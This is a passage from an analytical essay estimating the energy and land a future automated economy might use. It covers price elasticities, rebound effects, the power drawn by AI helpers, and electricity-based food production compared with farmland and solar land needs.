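The average Briton accounts for about 450 watts of electricity today, counting homes, industry, services and transport. Applying the European household estimates to homes and services, and the industrial estimates to industry, suggests that a tenfold price cut would raise this to between 1.8 and 2.4 kilowatts, still far below the lavish budget. Total energy use would grow by less, because some of the extra electricity would replace gas and petrol. Even at an elasticity of −1, the price would have to fall more than 2,000-fold before use reached a megawatt.

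These calculations extrapolate the estimates well beyond the evidence. American electricity prices, after inflation, stayed within a factor of two for most of a century, so nobody has observed how a country responds to a tenfold fall. The estimates for industry may be too high because they include factories moving to where power is cheap, which would not happen if it became cheap everywhere at once. The estimates for households may be too low because they mostly reflect people using more of what they already own, and very cheap electricity might also make new products worthwhile.

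Energy is often only one of the things an activity requires. Driving also takes time, so cheaper fuel alone does not make people drive much more. If cars drove themselves and passengers could work or sleep on the way, they would lose less time to travel, and fuel prices might have more effect on how much they travel. Automation could therefore raise demand for energy even if energy prices stayed the same.

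### What efficiency gives back

Better efficiency has a similar effect to a lower price. A boiler that needs half as much gas for the same warmth halves the fuel cost of heating, so people may heat more rooms or keep them warmer. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that is lost because people use more of the service.

We can estimate the rebound from price elasticities if we assume that people respond to cheaper warmth in the same way whether the fuel price fell or the boiler improved. If efficiency doubles and the elasticity is −0.3, people buy 23% more warmth and energy use falls by 38% instead of the expected 50%, so about a quarter of the saving is lost. At −0.55, nearly half is lost. At −1, use of the service doubles and no energy is saved, which would be the case for industry at the upper end of the European estimates.

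These figures probably overstate the rebound, because long-run price elasticities also reflect people buying more efficient equipment when energy is expensive. But they leave out the energy used by whatever people buy with the money they save. Someone who spends their heating savings on a flight saves less energy overall than the drop in their gas use.

Britain's experience since 2000 suggests that efficiency can improve faster than demand grows. People travelled further in 2023 than in 2000, but better efficiency offset the extra energy this would have required, according to the UK government. Household energy use fell even though the number of households grew. Efficiency may still have encouraged some extra travel, known as a rebound effect, since nobody knows how far people would have travelled with less efficient vehicles.

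### When money hardly matters

The very rich offer another test, because they can already buy nearly as much energy as they want. Emissions are a rough guide to how consumption rises as people get richer. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite an estimate that the richest tenth of the world's population emits four times as much as the poorest half combined, or twenty times as much per person. But the richest tenth includes hundreds of millions of people who still worry about bills, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much energy people use when money doesn't limit them.

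A large business jet burns about 1.4 tonnes of kerosene an hour. Each tonne contains 43 gigajoules, so the aircraft uses nearly 17 megawatts while it flies. An owner who flew alone for 500 hours a year, or about ten hours a week, would average 950 kilowatts from flying, almost the entire lavish budget, before counting any houses or boats. Carrying four guests would cut the figure per person to a fifth.

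The owner's time limits this kind of consumption more than the cost of fuel does. Faster travel loosens that limit because people can go farther, and usually use more energy, in each hour. The British government's figures for airlines in 2023 work out at 1.55 megajoules per passenger-kilometre, barely more than for road travel. But an airliner covers well over ten times the distance in an hour, so an hour of flying uses well over ten times as much energy per passenger as an hour on the road.

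Concorde, the supersonic airliner that flew until 2003, carried about 100 passengers and used roughly 80 tonnes of kerosene to cross the Atlantic. A Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX uses to carry crews of four into orbit, burns about 150 tonnes. For one passenger, the trips compare roughly as follows:

| Trip | Gigajoules | One trip a year, as average power | Trips a year that use 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
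| London to New York and back, ordinary airliner | 17 | 0.5 kilowatts | 1,800 |
| The same on Concorde | 69 | 2.2 kilowatts | 460 |
| The same, alone in a large business jet | 840 | 27 kilowatts | 37 |
| Into orbit, as one of four passengers | 1,600 | 51 kilowatts | 20 |

A single return trip on Concorde took nearly as much energy as the average person in the world uses in a year. One trip into orbit takes about twenty times that, not counting the energy used to make liquid oxygen or build the rocket. Physics would allow a trip that used far less energy, since an 80-kilogram person in orbit has only about 2.4 gigajoules of kinetic energy. Better rockets could greatly reduce the energy needed per trip, but cheaper trips would attract more travellers. If 10 billion people each went to orbit once a year on today's rockets, they would use about 500 terawatts, or 25 times present world energy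 use.

Most household consumption levels off partly because a person can occupy only one room or one vehicle at a time. This limit doesn't apply to possessions that keep running when nobody is using them, and a rich enough person could own many of them. For example, if the generators on a large yacht supply 300 kilowatts of electricity day and night for cooling, lighting and other services, they burn fuel at around 750 kilowatts, even when the owner is elsewhere.

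### Which wants level off

Demand for heating, lighting and food is the most likely to level off. People are comfortable within a narrow range of temperatures, a room needs only so much light, and appetite limits how much anyone eats. Energy use can still rise within these limits, because a larger house needs more heat to stay at the same temperature and meat takes more energy to produce than grain. But these increases are modest, and better equipment can offset them.

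Travel has levelled off in some countries at current speeds and prices, but nobody has shown that people would refuse faster journeys if they could afford them. There is even less evidence that demand levels off for things that use energy without taking up their owner's time.

The historical record covers too small a range of incomes to show whether such wants have a limit. A thousandfold rise in income is about ten doublings. American income per person went through fewer than two doublings between 1950 and 2017. Two centuries of growth made people in the richest countries perhaps 20 or 30 times richer, which is still fewer than five doublings. No society has ever had the incomes that the other five or more would bring.

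What people used energy for also changed. In 1776, Americans burned wood for heat, cooking and light. They later added steam engines and railways. By 1950 they had more than 50 million cars, and by 1955 more Americans were travelling by air than by train. Even if demand for firewood had levelled off completely, nobody in 1776 could have predicted from it how much energy their descendants would use. The rich-world budget covers roughly what people can buy now. The lavish budget leaves a hundredfold margin for wants that do not yet exist, but that margin is a guess.

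## Energy used by machines that work for people

People could use some of that margin for more help, such as a tutor for every child, a nurse at every bedside, and more research into every disease. Estimates of the energy needed for a decent life hardly count this help. Rao and Min's list includes hospitals and schools, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues count the energy it takes to build and run them. They add nothing for the nurses and teachers, because their food and homes are already counted in their own energy budgets. If a robot replaces a nurse, its electricity isn't counted unless someone adds it to the patient's budget.

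Leaving machines off the list makes little difference for most people today. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Ten messages a day use an average of a quarter of a watt. But in an AI economy, machines would do nearly all the teaching, nursing, research and manufacturing, and they could use more energy than everything on the list.

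### Where human use ends

Suppose a robot nurse draws 1,000 watts and looks after one patient who lives on the basic budget of 500 watts. The patient uses 1,500 watts if the robot's power counts as the patient's and 500 watts if it counts as the machine's, although nothing physical differs between the two cases.

It is also hard to know where to stop. The patient depends on the robot, on the factory that built it, and on the mine that supplied the factory. Call people's direct use D, the energy of all the machines that serve them S, and everything else R. Then the economy's total power is

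P = D + S + R

and the human share is either D / P or (D + S) / P. If all production finally serves people, R is zero, so D + S equals P and the second share is one by definition. It would be one whether everybody had 500 watts or a megawatt, and even if a single person enjoyed nearly all of it.

National statistics already work roughly this way. When statisticians divide the world's 20 terawatts by its population, they include the energy used by every mine, army and data centre. The rich-world budget comes from figures like these, so it already includes a good deal of the energy used by machines that work for people today.

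Under the wider definition, the human share can be tiny only if most of the economy does something other than serve people. It might build more machines, which serves people only if someone eventually uses what those machines make. It might also arm states against each other or pursue the machines' own aims. People who say that a tiny fraction would keep everyone well seldom say which of these purposes the rest would serve.

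### Shulman's million watts

The lavish budget is one megawatt per person. Each of 10 billion people would get that much if an automated economy harvested 5% of the Earth's sunlight, the low end of the range Shulman gives in his interview with 80,000 Hours. At the high end, 10%, each would get two megawatts.

Harvesting even the lower figure of 5% would mean covering a quarter of the planet with solar panels, an area nearly as large as all its land. This assumes that half the light reaches the ground and that panels convert 40% of that into electricity. Shulman points out that most sunlight falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and that nuclear reactors could provide the energy instead. The Earth would have to shed the heat with either source.

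He then asks what a million watts could run. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100, so a megawatt could power either 50,000 machines that think as efficiently as a brain or 10,000 robots that run as efficiently as a body.

Shulman also estimates the dollar value of the machines' thinking. A machine running continuously works 8,760 hours a year, which at $100 an hour comes to $876,000. He rounds this up to $1 million, so 50,000 such machines would do $50 billion of skilled work a year for each person, or $44 billion without the rounding. This would not be an income in the ordinary sense, because skilled work would no longer cost $100 an hour if everyone had 50,000 experts. Shulman expects the price of a doctor's or lawyer's time to collapse relative to the price of a piece of toast.

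The weak point is the assumption that each helper will run on 20 watts. Brains think at that power, so physics allows it, but engineers may not achieve it. The number of helpers a megawatt can run depends on whether they do.

### A thousand helpers each

Suppose everyone has 1,000 machine helpers, a fiftieth of Shulman's 50,000. They work day and night, so they put in as many hours as more than 4,000 people working a normal week. The total power they need is

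power for helpers = people × helpers per person × watts per helper

| Power per helper | Per person | For 10 billion people | Multiple of world energy use in 2025 | Share of Shulman's 10,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, like a brain | 20 kilowatts | 200 terawatts | 10 | 2% |
| 100 watts, like a body | 100 kilowatts | 1,000 terawatts | 50 | 10% |
| 1 kilowatt, roughly like present hardware | 1 megawatt | 10,000 terawatts | 500 | 100% |

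If helpers that use a kilowatt each took all of the economy's power, the same number at 20 watts each would take 2% of it. Food, home and travel together use 231 watts per person in Millward-Hopkins's British budget, about as much as a dozen 20-watt helpers or a quarter of the power of a one-kilowatt helper. If each person had 1,000 one-kilowatt helpers, making them 1% more efficient would save 10 kilowatts per person, as much as the whole rich-world budget. So unless people want very few helpers, the efficiency of computing affects the human share far more than diets, insulation or electric cars do.

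### Whether a kilowatt is about right

Shulman thinks Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about as many calculations per second as a human brain, though he notes it has less memory. Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts. A data centre also needs power for other processors, networks and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the whole facility draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips at peak. That estimate is for a newer system, but applied to an H100 it gives 1.7 kilowatts. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* puts the chips' share at 50% to 60% in the largest data centres, which would give 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts.

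Newer chips draw more power. Nvidia's Rubin will reportedly use 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, or about 5.6 kilowatts with Epoch's overhead. It also does far more calculation than an H100, so it might run several helpers at once.

A kilowatt therefore looks slightly low for a helper with an H100 to itself. But today's AI systems rarely have a chip to themselves, because servers save energy by handling many users' requests together. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in which an agent working through tasks one after another used 63 times as much energy for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced as a fully loaded server did. Part of the gap arose because the agent kept re-reading a growing record of its work and the chips sat idle while it ran other programs.

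Two heavy users have estimated how much energy their own agents use. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) started with an estimate of the energy used by a long chatbot query. He divided it between input and output text in proportion to what the developer Anthropic charges for each, then applied the results to his own logs. He estimated that his agents used 1,300 watt-hours on a typical day, when he ran two or three of them for a few hours. If a few hours means four, each agent drew between 110 and 160 watts while it worked.

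In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that his agents used 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day over eight weeks in mid-2026, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9. The central estimate averages 125 watts, more than it takes to feed a person in the British budget. About 96% of the text his agents processed was their own earlier work, which they re-read at every step, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy re-reading takes.

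These estimates suggest that a working software agent needs roughly 100 to 200 watts. But such an agent cannot yet fully replace a person, even at a desk. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch staff gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own work, and none met the standard they expect of employees. An agent that did might need more computing, and one that lifted patients would also need a body. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task, which would be a better basis for these estimates than watts per chip.

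One kilowatt is a tolerable guess for present hardware, but it could be wrong by a factor of five or more in either direction. It would also go out of date quickly, because leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, going from a kilowatt to the brain's 20 watts would take just under 12 years. Better software could shorten that time, but the trend could also stall long before chips match the brain.

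### How much help people would want

AI's energy use has so far risen despite gains in efficiency. Hausfather notes that cheaper computing has led people to use more of it, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency. The added use has outweighed the energy saved, which for boilers and cars would be called a rebound of more than 100%.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects this to continue. He wants everyone to have a dedicated AI chip working for them even while they sleep, which would take 10 billion chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future*. If they were Rubin chips, they would need about 56 terawatts, nearly three times the world's present energy use. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he concedes that nobody is on course to build close to that many, but he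 also calls one chip per person a good baseline and predicts that demand will exceed supply. His company sells computing, so he has a reason to predict high demand. He estimates in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that only 10 or 20 million people use agents, and rapid growth from such a small base is not evidence of where demand would stop.

Personal care probably does have a ceiling, because it takes up the recipient's time. Someone who needs constant attention needs only one machine carer that can work around the clock. With a tutor, a cook, a cleaner, a driver and a few others, a very well-staffed household might have ten helpers per person. At 100 watts each, they would use 1 kilowatt per person, or 10 terawatts for everybody. Even at a kilowatt each, they would use 10 kilowatts per person, which would only double the rich-world budget. People might want cleverer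 carers, which could take larger models, but Shulman's robot nanny is good at its job partly because it has learned from millions of other children, and machines can share that learning.

Medical research doesn't take up anyone's time in this way, and people will presumably want more of it as long as they fall ill and die. Shulman calls medicine a luxury good, meaning that people and countries spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. But one discovery can serve all 10 billion people, so nobody needs a private team of researchers. If everyone's 1,000 helpers worked on medicine, there would be 10 trillion medical researchers, around a million times the number of scientists now working in all fields.

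It's hard to say whether the last trillion would find anything useful. Drugs still have to be tested on people, whose bodies take time to respond, and more thinking may add little until the results come in. Shulman's example of steeply falling returns is weather forecasting, where a trillionfold larger economy might extend local forecasts by a week or so. But falling returns do not end demand when power is cheap, and a rich society might well use a terawatt for a small chance of curing a rare cancer.

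There is less reason to expect energy use to level off where people use machines against each other. If one side in a lawsuit doubles its legal team, or one country doubles its army, the other has reason to do the same, and neither ends up better off.

Personal care seems to require far fewer than 1,000 helpers per person, but research or rivalry could occupy all of them. Carers have to be near the people they look after, while AI researchers could run on chips in orbit and send their results down, as Shulman suggests.

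### Three accounts

Since no single boundary is right for every purpose, anyone estimating the human share should give three figures.

The first is direct use, the energy for people's food, homes, travel and goods. It is the right figure for estimating how much energy it would take to keep everyone well.

The second measure adds the energy used by machines that provide services to people, including a share of the energy used to build them. The energy used for research that benefits everyone can be divided equally among people. The measure excludes machines that only enlarge the economy, until people use what they produce. It also excludes machines working for their own ends, though their welfare may matter too.

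The third is the economy's total power supply, which is the amount there is to divide. Anyone who counts all of it as human use should say that this makes the human share 100% by definition.

For Shulman's 10,000-terawatt economy, with the rich-world budget as direct use and 1,000 helpers each, the accounts come out as follows:

| Account | Helpers at 20 watts | Helpers at 1 kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
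| Direct use | 100 terawatts (1%) | 100 terawatts (1%) |
| Direct use and machine services | 300 terawatts (3%) | 10,100 terawatts (101%) |
| Whole economy | 10,000 terawatts (100%) | 10,000 terawatts (100%) |

The direct share is 1% in both columns. But if each helper uses a kilowatt, the economy could not give people what they want even if it did nothing else.

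## How much land people need

Unlike energy, the supply of land can't grow unless the economy expands beyond Earth. People farm more than a third of the land outside Antarctica, so the human share is already large. It will become small only if people can feed and power themselves from much less land and don't want the rest for other reasons.

### How people use land now

FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, puts farmland at 4,800 million hectares in 2023. That is 48 million square kilometres out of about 130 million. Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) compares farmland with habitable land, which leaves out glaciers, deserts and other barren ground, and puts farming's share at 44%. Habitable land therefore comes to about 109 million square kilometres,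 divided roughly like this:

| Use | Million square kilometres | Share of habitable land |
|---|---|---|
| Grazing | 32 | 29% |
| Crops | 16 | 15% |
| Forest | 40 | 37% |
| Towns and roads | 1 | 1% |
| Scrub, wild grassland, lakes and rivers | 20 | 18% |

The figure for grazing is the least certain, because it is hard to tell how heavily herders use dry rangeland.

Half of all cropland grows food that people eat directly, 38% grows animal feed, and 12% grows crops for biofuels, textiles and other non-food products. These figures come from a 2018 review by Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek, who combined data from 38,700 farms in 119 countries. Our World in Data calculates that livestock uses 80% of farmland, counting both pasture and cropland for feed. Meat, dairy and farmed fish provide 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein.

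If 10 billion people ate today's average diet and yields stayed the same, growing their food would take about 56 million square kilometres, or 43% of all land. If they also ate twice as much animal food per person, livestock alone would need about 93 million square kilometres, or 85% of habitable land. That is probably too high, since farmers would meet much of the extra demand with chickens and pigs, which need less land than cattle. Still, a rich population that wanted more meat could run out of land long before it ran out of energy.

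### What changes if people stop eating animals

Giving up animal products would save more land than any other change in diet. *Electro-agriculture* (Crandall, Harland-Dunaway et al., 2024) uses an estimate that this change would reduce farmland by 76%.

The FAO-based figures allow a rough check. About 8 million square kilometres of crops now supply 83% of calories and 62% of protein. At the same yields, growing the other 17% of calories would take another 1.6 million square kilometres, and growing the other 38% of protein would take about 5 million. Both are less than the 6 million now used to grow animal feed. Farmland for food would fall from 46 million square kilometres to between 10 and 13 million, a cut of 72% to 79%. This assumes the extra crops would be much like those people eat now. A shift towards beans and soya would supply the protein from less land.

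Feeding 10 billion people a plant-based diet would take 12 to 16 million square kilometres, so today's cropland would be just about enough. Nearly all the land saved would be pasture. Much of it is too dry, steep or cold for crops, which is one argument for keeping animals on it, but some of it could be used for forests or solar panels instead.

### Higher yields

Farmers could also grow the same food on less land by narrowing the yield gap, which is the difference between what a field produces and what it could produce with the best seed, enough water and fertiliser, and good control of weeds and pests. Robots could help by treating each plant separately, working at night and spotting disease early. They might help most where farmers lack fertiliser, irrigation and machinery, as in much of Africa.

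The land needed is the amount of food divided by the yield, so doubling average yields would halve the cropland needed for a plant-based diet, to between 6 and 8 million square kilometres. Doubling would be hard in places that already farm intensively. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) notes that past gains came mainly from breeding plants that put a larger share of their growth into grain, and that this share is now close to its limit. Further large gains would probably require changing photosynthesis.

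Choosing different crops can save as much land as improving them. A square metre of maize yields 2,640 kilocalories a year on average, and a square metre of wheat 1,390, according to Leger and colleagues. Someone who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs 350 square metres of maize or 660 of wheat. Ten billion people could get all their calories from 3.5 million square kilometres of maize. Real diets take much more land because people also eat fruit, vegetables and nuts, and waste some of what farmers grow.

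### Whether higher yields spare land

Land sparing means farming less land more intensively so that the rest can return to nature. The alternative, land sharing, spreads less intensive farming over a larger area and leaves room for wildlife among the crops. Sparing suits species that need large undisturbed habitats. But intensive farms can pollute the rivers and soils around them, and the land they free up may not return to nature.

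Recent history offers some support for land sparing. According to FAO, the value of farm output per hectare rose by over 60% between 2001 and 2023, while total farmland shrank by 2%. Producing the 2023 harvest at the 2001 output per hectare would have taken almost 30 million square kilometres more land, about the area of Africa. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because scarcer food would have cost more and people would have bought less. Some of the rise in value may also reflect a switch to more valuable crops rather than an increase in the amount of food grown.

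Pasture shrank by 150 million hectares, but cropland grew by about 80 million. It expanded by 75 million hectares in Africa, 25 million in South America and 20 million in South-eastern Asia, and contracted in North America and parts of Europe. Global maps by Potapov and colleagues (2022), which FAO cites, show that cropland expanded faster as the century went on. Since farmers often clear forest or savanna in one region while abandoning fields in another, a small net change can hide a large loss of old habitats.

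Higher yields can even encourage more farming, through the same rebound that follows when boilers become more efficient. If the price of a crop falls in proportion to the rise in yield, then

new land / old land = (new yield / old yield)^(e − 1)

where e is the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign. Suppose yields double. If e is 0.5, people buy 41% more and the crop needs 29% less land. If e is 1.5, they buy nearly three times as much and the crop needs 41% more land.

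For world food as a whole, e is probably well below 1, because people can eat only so much. It can be far above 1 for a single region that exports palm oil or coffee, since lower costs let its farmers take customers from other regions. Better yields may therefore save land worldwide but lead farmers to clear forest where yields improve. Demand for oil crops seems to have kept up with supply. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) reports that their output rose by 50% between 2010 and 2024 and that their harvested area was among the fastest growing, though higher incomes and biofuels probably contributed too.

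In an AI economy with the population fixed at 10 billion, the rebound from people eating more would be limited, but the rebound from other uses might not be, because cheap crops could be turned into meat, fuel or plastic. Fields might also be used for computing before they can return to the wild. Higher yields make that return possible, but the land must also be protected.

### Growing crops indoors

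An indoor farm stacks crops in layers under electric light. One hectare of ground with ten layers and four harvests a year could produce as much as 40 hectares harvested once a year. Adding layers raises the yield, so land area hardly limits production.

Electricity does. Crandall and colleagues put the share of electricity that grow lights lose as heat at 30% to 50%, and cooling systems then use more power to remove that heat. The best plants convert 3% to 6% of sunlight into biomass in ideal conditions. They can use only about half of sunlight's wavelengths, so under lamps that emit only usable light, they might convert 6% to 12%. About half of a grain plant is edible. Multiplying these factors gives

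electricity to food = (50% to 70%) × (6% to 12%) × 50% = 1.5% to 4.2%

A kilogram of grain contains about 4 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so growing it indoors would take roughly 90 to 260 kilowatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling. Lettuce suits indoor farms much better because it is mostly water and sells for far more per kilogram than wheat.

Growing staple crops indoors to feed 10 billion people would take 29 to 81 terawatts, or 1.5 to 4 times the world's present energy use. Solar farms supplying 10 watts per square metre would cover 3 to 8 million square kilometres to provide that power. Fields of maize or wheat could supply the same calories on 3.5 to 6.6 million square kilometres. Indoor farming would therefore save little or no land on staple crops unless the electricity came from a more compact source, such as nuclear reactors.

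### Food without photosynthesis

Microbes can make food from electricity without light. Solar panels power an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Bacteria in a tank grow by combining the hydrogen with carbon dioxide, and the factory then dries them into a powder. Leger and colleagues calculated how much energy remains after each step when the carbon dioxide comes from the air. The table compares their figures with those for a crop, starting with 1,000 units of sunlight falling on the land.

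| Crop | Units left | Solar panels and bacteria | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on the field | 1,000 | Sunlight on the solar farm | 1,000 |
| Wavelengths that plants can use | 500 | Electricity | 49 |
| Biomass in ideal conditions | 30–60 | Electricity for making hydrogen | 34 |
| Biomass in practice | 10 | Hydrogen | 24 |
| Food, for average maize | 2 | Dried bacteria | 8 |
| | | Purified protein | 4 |

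The figure for biomass in practice comes from *Influence of Acidic pH on Hydrogen and Acetate Production*, which estimates that C4 plants such as maize convert about 1% of the energy in sunlight into biomass, compared with nearly 6% in the best conditions. Fields are also bare or half grown for much of the year, and part of each plant is inedible, so the food contains only about 0.2% of the energy in the year's sunlight.

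Solar farms lose most of the energy at the first step, when they turn sunlight into electricity. A typical solar cell converts about 20% of sunlight in standard tests, but the median farm in a sample of 628 large ones converted only 4.9% of the light falling on its land. Panels cover only about half the ground, because rows packed closer together would shade each other, and dirt, heat and electrical equipment cause further losses. Running the bacterial tanks, capturing carbon dioxide, making fertiliser and drying the product then use about 30% of the electricity.

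Even so, bacteria yield about four times as many calories per hectare as maize, and their advantage in protein is even larger. Leger and colleagues estimate that bacteria could make 15 tonnes of protein a year on a sunny hectare, enough for more than 500 people. Soya, the best of the main crops for protein, would yield 1.1 tonnes, enough for 40. At those rates, less than 200,000 square kilometres of solar farms could supply all the protein that 10 billion people need, compared with 2.5 million square kilometres of soya.

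Replacing calories is harder than replacing protein. Bacteria contain a lot of nucleic acid, which can cause gout in people who eat too much of it, so Leger and colleagues assume that food factories would keep only the protein. That loses nearly half of the energy, and people can't live on protein alone. Other methods could supply the rest, such as the solar-powered system for making sugar from carbon dioxide in *Solar-driven sugar production directly from CO2 via a customizable electrocatalytic–biocatalytic flow system*.

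Crandall and colleagues propose electro-agriculture, in which electrolysers turn carbon dioxide into acetate, a form of the acid in vinegar. Yeast, mushrooms and some algae can grow on acetate in the dark. Crops are more difficult because the metabolic pathway that lets germinating seeds build tissue from acetate shuts down once the plant begins to photosynthesise. Engineers would have to switch it back on. Early trials with lettuce, rice and tomato look promising, but nobody can yet grow a field's worth of grain this way.

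Crandall and colleagues put the efficiency from sunlight to food at about 4%, four times their figure for photosynthesis. They multiply 22% for solar panels by 39% for making acetate and 42% for growth, which they measured in algae. But the 22% covers only the panels, and a solar farm also has gaps between its rows. Replacing it with Leger's 4.9% for the whole site lowers the result to 0.8%, the same as for dried bacteria.

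They claim that electro-agriculture could reduce American farmland by 88%, from 4.9 million square kilometres to about 0.6 million. Most of that reduction comes from giving up animal products, which would cut farmland to 1.2 million square kilometres even with ordinary crops.

Crandall and colleagues estimate that feeding the United States would take 19,600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 6.7 kilowatts per person. That is probably several times too high, because they assume that each person eats 2.5 kilograms of biomass a day. This looks like the weight of ordinary food including its water, but they count it as dry. They acknowledge that the estimate is simplified.

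### From pilot plant to world supply

Commercial production is tiny. The Finnish company Solar Foods makes a protein powder called Solein from hydrogen-fed bacteria, and its first factory can produce 160 tonnes a year. Solar Foods (2026) plans a second factory with a capacity of 6,400 tonnes a year and expects the first half of it to start operating at the end of 2028.

That factory may not be built. Food Engineering's *Solar Foods Receives €78M for Second Factory* (2026) reports that the public funding depends on a final investment decision and on the company finding the rest of the money. Salkunrakentaja's *Solar Foods etenee tuotantosuunnitelmissaan* (2026) reports that Solar Foods still had practically no revenue in March 2026.

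The European Food Safety Authority has concluded that Solein, Solar Foods' protein ingredient, is safe in selected foods (FoodBev Media, *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient*). Products containing it are already on sale in Singapore and the United States. Agronomics, an investor in Solar Foods, expects full European approval to take another seven to nine months (*Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*).

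A factory producing 6,400 tonnes a year would supply enough calories for about 33,000 people, at the energy content Leger and colleagues assume for bacteria. Feeding ten billion people would take about 300,000 such factories. Cost is another obstacle for now. Leger and colleagues estimate $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, which is competitive with whey or pea protein but several times the price of soya meal. Machines that build factories could greatly lower that cost, since most of it goes on electricity and equipment for making hydrogen.

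### The least land that could feed everyone

Suppose factories could make a complete diet from electricity. A diet of 2,500 kilocalories a day is 121 watts, so 10 billion people would eat 1.2 terawatts of food. If 20% of the electricity ended up as food, and solar farms supplied 20 watts per square metre, the land needed would be

1.2 × 10^12 watts / (0.20 × 20 watts per square metre) = 3 × 10^11 square metres

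or 300,000 square kilometres. That is about the size of Italy, and 0.2% of all land.

Both assumptions are optimistic. The 20% efficiency matches what Solar Foods claims for its own product in *Does Solein production consume a lot of energy?*, but published estimates that include capturing carbon dioxide from the air are lower. In Leger's data, a solar farm in a sunny place that receives an average of 228 watts per square metre turns about 4.3% of that sunlight into electricity, or about 10 watts per square metre instead of the assumed 20. Newer panels and tighter spacing could raise that output.

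| Electricity that becomes food | Source of the estimate | Electricity needed | Land at 20 watts per square metre | Land at 10 watts per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Solar Foods | 6 terawatts | 300,000 km² | 610,000 km² |
| 16% | Leger and colleagues, whole bacteria | 8 terawatts | 380,000 km² | 760,000 km² |
| 13% | Crandall and colleagues, acetate | 9 terawatts | 470,000 km² | 930,000 km² |
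| 8% | Leger and colleagues, protein only | 15 terawatts | 760,000 km² | 1,500,000 km² |

Even the worst case takes only 1.2% of all land, about a tenth of what a plant-based diet would need at today's yields. But producing each person's food this way would take between 600 and 1,500 watts of electricity, more than the entire basic energy budget of 500 watts. In the British version of that budget, food takes only 101 watts, because the budget doesn't count the sunlight that grows the crops.

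Making food in factories might well suit an AI economy with plenty of electricity and little spare land, but an economy limited to the energy the world uses now would do better to keep growing food in fields.

### Land for energy

The same arithmetic gives the land that people's other energy would take, if all of it came from solar farms on land.

| Budget | Total power | Land at 20 watts per square metre | Land at 10 watts per square metre |
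|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 terawatts | 0.25 million km² (0.2%) | 0.5 million km² (0.4%) |
| Rich-world | 100 terawatts | 5 million km² (4%) | 10 million km² (8%) |
| Lavish | 10,000 terawatts | 500 million km² (380%) | 1,000 million km² (770%) |

Electrification could cut the rich-world figures to a half or a third of their current level. Solar farms can be built in deserts or share land with grazing sheep, so they need not displace crops or forests. Storage, cables and access roads would add somewhat to the total.

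At 20 watts per square metre, the lavish budget would take nearly the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included. Shulman's figure of a quarter of the planet implies about 78 watts per square metre, around eight times what solar farms achieved in Leger's data. Shulman assumes panels twice as efficient as today's, with no gaps between them.

Machine helpers would take far more land than food factories. If each person had 1,000 helpers at 20 watts each, powering them would take 10 to 20 million square kilometres of land, roughly the area that now grows all the world's crops. Putting the research helpers in orbit would leave more land for people.

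### Land that people want for its own sake

Farmland can shrink because most people want it only for the food it produces, and few would miss it if a factory made the same food. People also want land itself, for space, scenery, wild nature and attachment to particular places. Better machines can do much less to reduce that demand.

Living space is the easiest of these to reduce, because buildings can have many floors. Towns and roads now cover roughly 130 square metres per person. If 10 billion people lived in households of four, each with a plot of 1,000 square metres, they would need 2.5 million square kilometres, or about 2% of habitable land. A hectare for each household would take 25 million square kilometres, and a hectare for each person would take 100 million, or 92% of habitable land. The lavish energy budget is 2,000 times the basic one, but land use could not grow by a similar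 factor, because dividing habitable land equally would give each person only 1.1 hectares, including forests and mountains.

A tower of flats can house a suburb's residents on less land, but it doesn't create more coastline or countryside. Some people also want farmland to remain farmland. Herders may value their way of life more than the meat it produces, and people visit terraced vineyards for more than the wine. A community that wants to keep farming will still need its fields even if factory food is cheaper.

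Wild nature needs space because large animals roam widely and rivers depend on whole valleys. Many forest species cannot survive in scattered pieces of forest, even if the pieces add up to a large area. People disagree about how much wilderness they want, but keeping all of today's forests, scrub and natural grasslands would take about 60 million square kilometres, or 46% of the world's land, however efficiently people produced food and energy.

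Places that people are attached to have no substitute. A family that wants to stay in the valley where its grandparents are buried will not be satisfied with an equal area elsewhere, and believers cannot move their holy city to cheaper land. Virtual landscapes may partly satisfy the wish for scenery, but probably not these attachments.

People can meet some of these demands by sharing land. Millions can enjoy the same national park, and someone can value a rainforest without visiting it, so the land needed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people who want it. But a park open to 10 billion people is unlikely to offer much solitude, and people tend to want more room as they get richer.

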